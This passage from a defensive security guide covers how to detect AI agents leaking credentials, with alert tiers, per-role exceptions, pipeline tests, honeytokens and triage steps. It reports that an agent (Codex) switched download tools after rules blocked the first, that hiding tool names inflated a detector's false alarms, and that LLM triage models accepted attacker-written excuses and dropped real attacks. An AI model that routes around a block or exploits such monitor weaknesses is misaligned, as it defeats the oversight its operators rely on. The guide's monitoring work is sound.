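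Elastic suggests reducing noise elsewhere, for instance by ignoring repeated package installations on dedicated build machines. The Hacker News describes a similar approach by Sophos. A defender can narrow an execution rule by the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from, but should keep the credential rules.

The base-rate calculation doesn't refute this advice, but it does limit where an operator can follow it. A team that receives 500 credential alerts a day will end up ignoring them, so each alert that stands alone has to be precise. Dividing signals by how much they prove makes that possible:

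| Signal | On its own | When another signal joins it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complete secret in interpreter output | Respond at once | Treat as urgent if someone has used it in a new place |
| A role calls a new service from a new network | Respond at once | Treat as urgent if the agent also printed the role's key |
| An internal connection with no sign of credentials | Review the same day | Respond at once if a credential-like string follows |
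| A value printed after a name such as `password` | Review the same day | Respond at once if the agent had just contacted an unapproved internal service |
| A key identifier alone, or a mention of an internal address | Store it | Review the same day if the session also contains a blocked attempt |

### Tuning by agent role

A rule's false-alarm rate depends on what the agent does for a living. Coding agents print test keys and Git hashes every day, while a finance agent has little reason to print either. An exception for a whole product such as Claude Code would therefore silence useful alerts wherever the company uses it. Each role should have its own exceptions:

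| Role | Expected activity | Exception | Alerts to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance reports | A library fetches credentials, and the agent reads a billing database | Fetches by the library, and that database's address and port | The metadata address in a script, or any key in the output |
| Coding | The agent contacts test servers and prints sample keys | Named test servers and exact sample values | Access to browser or system credential stores, or any other complete key |
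| Customer support | The agent reads and updates tickets | The ticket system's address and port | Any other internal connection |

An operator should retest thresholds based on normal behaviour whenever an agent changes model or gains a tool. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs of one agent and then applied it to an agent that used a different model for the same tasks. The monitor did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After retraining on the new agent, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 89% of the time. Dubey studied task failures rather than attacks, but Abbasi and colleagues found a similar weakness in attack detection. When they hid the names of all the tools that one detector had learned, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%.

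Fixed checks can transfer better between agents. In one comparison, Dubey's monitor raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, whereas checks that recalculated the agent's total from its tool results raised none. Patterns for keys with a known prefix are similar because they depend on the issuer's key format rather than the agent's behavior. A company can probably use the same patterns for all its agents and tune only the rules about destinations, new services and unusual sequences for each role.

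Exceptions reduce false alarms but can also hide attacks. When Canale suppressed the rules that fired on each identity's normal activity, false alarms fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while recall fell only from 69% to 60%. But the tuned rules caught just 22% of attacks of types that Canale wrote after the tuning, compared with 85% of attacks of earlier types. Every exception should have an owner and an expiry date, and someone other than its author should test it with a leak that the author hasn't seen.

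### Testing from the tool call to the alert

To run a test, the operator needs a dummy credential, which has the right format but grants no access, and a small web server at an internal address. The server returns a fixed line of text and logs each request. The operator then has an agent run a script that contacts the server and prints the dummy credential. The agent should have the same software and logging settings as production agents, and the server must not be on the agent's approved list.

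Each test should put a unique number in the web address and beside the credential, so that the tester can trace that number through every system. Maiorano uses the same principle for rules generated from simulated attacks, where each rule carries a reference to the test that produced it.

| Stage | What the tester checks | What a failure may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emission | The server logged the request, and the interpreter returned the credential | The sandbox blocked the request, or the model declined to run the script |
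| Tool record | The arguments contain the address, and the output contains the whole credential | A content setting is off, or the software cut the text |
| Host record | The sensor logged the process and its connection | The sensor ignores the address or started too late |
| Collector | The expected fingerprint has replaced the credential, and the address is still readable | The redaction is broken or too broad |
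| SIEM | The record has the expected time and field names | An update renamed a field, or the record got lost |
| Rule | The query finds the record | The pattern changed when someone moved it to this SIEM |
| Alert | The right team received it, with the right severity and on time | An exception suppressed it, or it went to the wrong queue |
| Investigation | An analyst can get from the alert to the user, prompt and role | An identifier is missing |

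Pasting a fake record into the SIEM is quicker, but it tests only the later stages, and many faults occur earlier.

The metadata service needs its own test, in which a script can safely request the machine's region. To test the last part of the combined rule, the operator can create a cloud identity that can make one harmless call, have the test agent print the identity's key, and then use the key from a company network that agents never use. The call has to succeed because Elastic's execution-role rule ignores refused calls.

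The operator should then repeat the test with the credential in places where it is harder to detect, such as inside JSON, near the end of a long output, in a failed call and in a subagent's session. The operator should also test harmless look-alikes, including a software version number, a Git hash, a key from AWS's documentation and a routine fetch by a library. None of these should raise an alert that an analyst has to answer.

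Maiorano's results show how easily testers can misread a pass. The rules matched every log line that Maiorano had built from the rules' own keywords, but an early version matched none of 50 harmful prompts from a public collection. A successful test with a self-made example shows that the pipeline works, but it doesn't show whether the rule will recognise a real leak. In another test, rules for web requests raised no false alarms on 50 harmless requests, but only because converting the rules for the SIEM had stopped their patterns from matching. Small samples also give imprecise results. Maiorano's prompt rules matched 2 of 26 harmless prompts (7.7%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

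Some operators permanently leave dummy credentials, known as honeytokens, as bait. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), any interaction with a honeytoken is an unambiguous violation because it has no legitimate purpose. A honeytoken can also reveal a theft when nobody detected the original break-in. The claim that any interaction is a violation is weaker for agents. Sophos watched OpenAI's Codex switch from one download tool to another after its rules blocked the first, and an agent that is just as persistent after an access error might read every settings file it can find, including one that contains a honeytoken. Reading a honeytoken is therefore weak evidence of a violation, but using one to log in is much stronger evidence.

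*Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives a formula for how many to plant. If a thief can see *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens and picks one at random, the chance of detection is:

P = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the alarm fails. With one real key, three honeytokens and a 5% failure rate, P is about 71%. This is an upper estimate because a thief may recognise honeytokens made from a standard template.

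### Triage and response

When the output contains a complete credential, the analyst should deal with the credential before investigating why the agent printed it. For weaker alerts, the analyst should start at step 3.

1. Restrict the role or replace the credential.
2. Copy the original output, the local transcript and the host records before anything deletes them.
3. Find out whether the agent or a person acted. Fishbein notes that an agent's actions appear under the user's name, even if the user doesn't know about them. Before agents, activity that a user couldn't explain usually suggested a takeover of the machine. The tool call and the process tree can now show whether an agent was responsible.
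4. Rebuild the session from the prompt onwards, including permission decisions, earlier tool results and later calls.
5. Search the cloud audit log for the key and the role, and the relevant login records for a password. Then search for the credential's fingerprint in other agents' output.
6. Decide on the most likely cause and record the evidence for it.
7. Remove any planted instruction, correct the agent's permissions, and add the case to the regular tests.

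The sixth step may not produce a clear answer. Elastic describes a developer's Mac on which programs started by Claude Code logged in to a web address from a free tunnelling service, downloaded spending figures and made a local service reachable from the internet. They also installed a background task to keep the connection alive. Several rules fired, but none covered the whole sequence. The evidence fitted a developer managing a private dashboard remotely, but also something more serious. Elastic advises writing down both explanations and not closing the alert merely because the parent program is trusted. Asking the developer would be an easy next step.

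Automation can reduce this work but may also discard real incidents. Intezer's platform automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts in Fishbein's data and passed 5.4% to a person. In Canale's simulation, language models that reviewed every combined alert removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The models also accepted plausible excuses in text that an attacker could write. A comment in a script is therefore not evidence that someone approved the script, and the analyst should look for the approval in the company's own records.

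Canale got better results when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts to analysts without consulting the model. This left the model to judge only 25 detected attacks in three simulated runs. It missed none of them, though it missed four in three later runs. An operator could apply the same policy here by sending a person every alert about a complete credential or a new use of a leaked key, and letting the model sort the rest.
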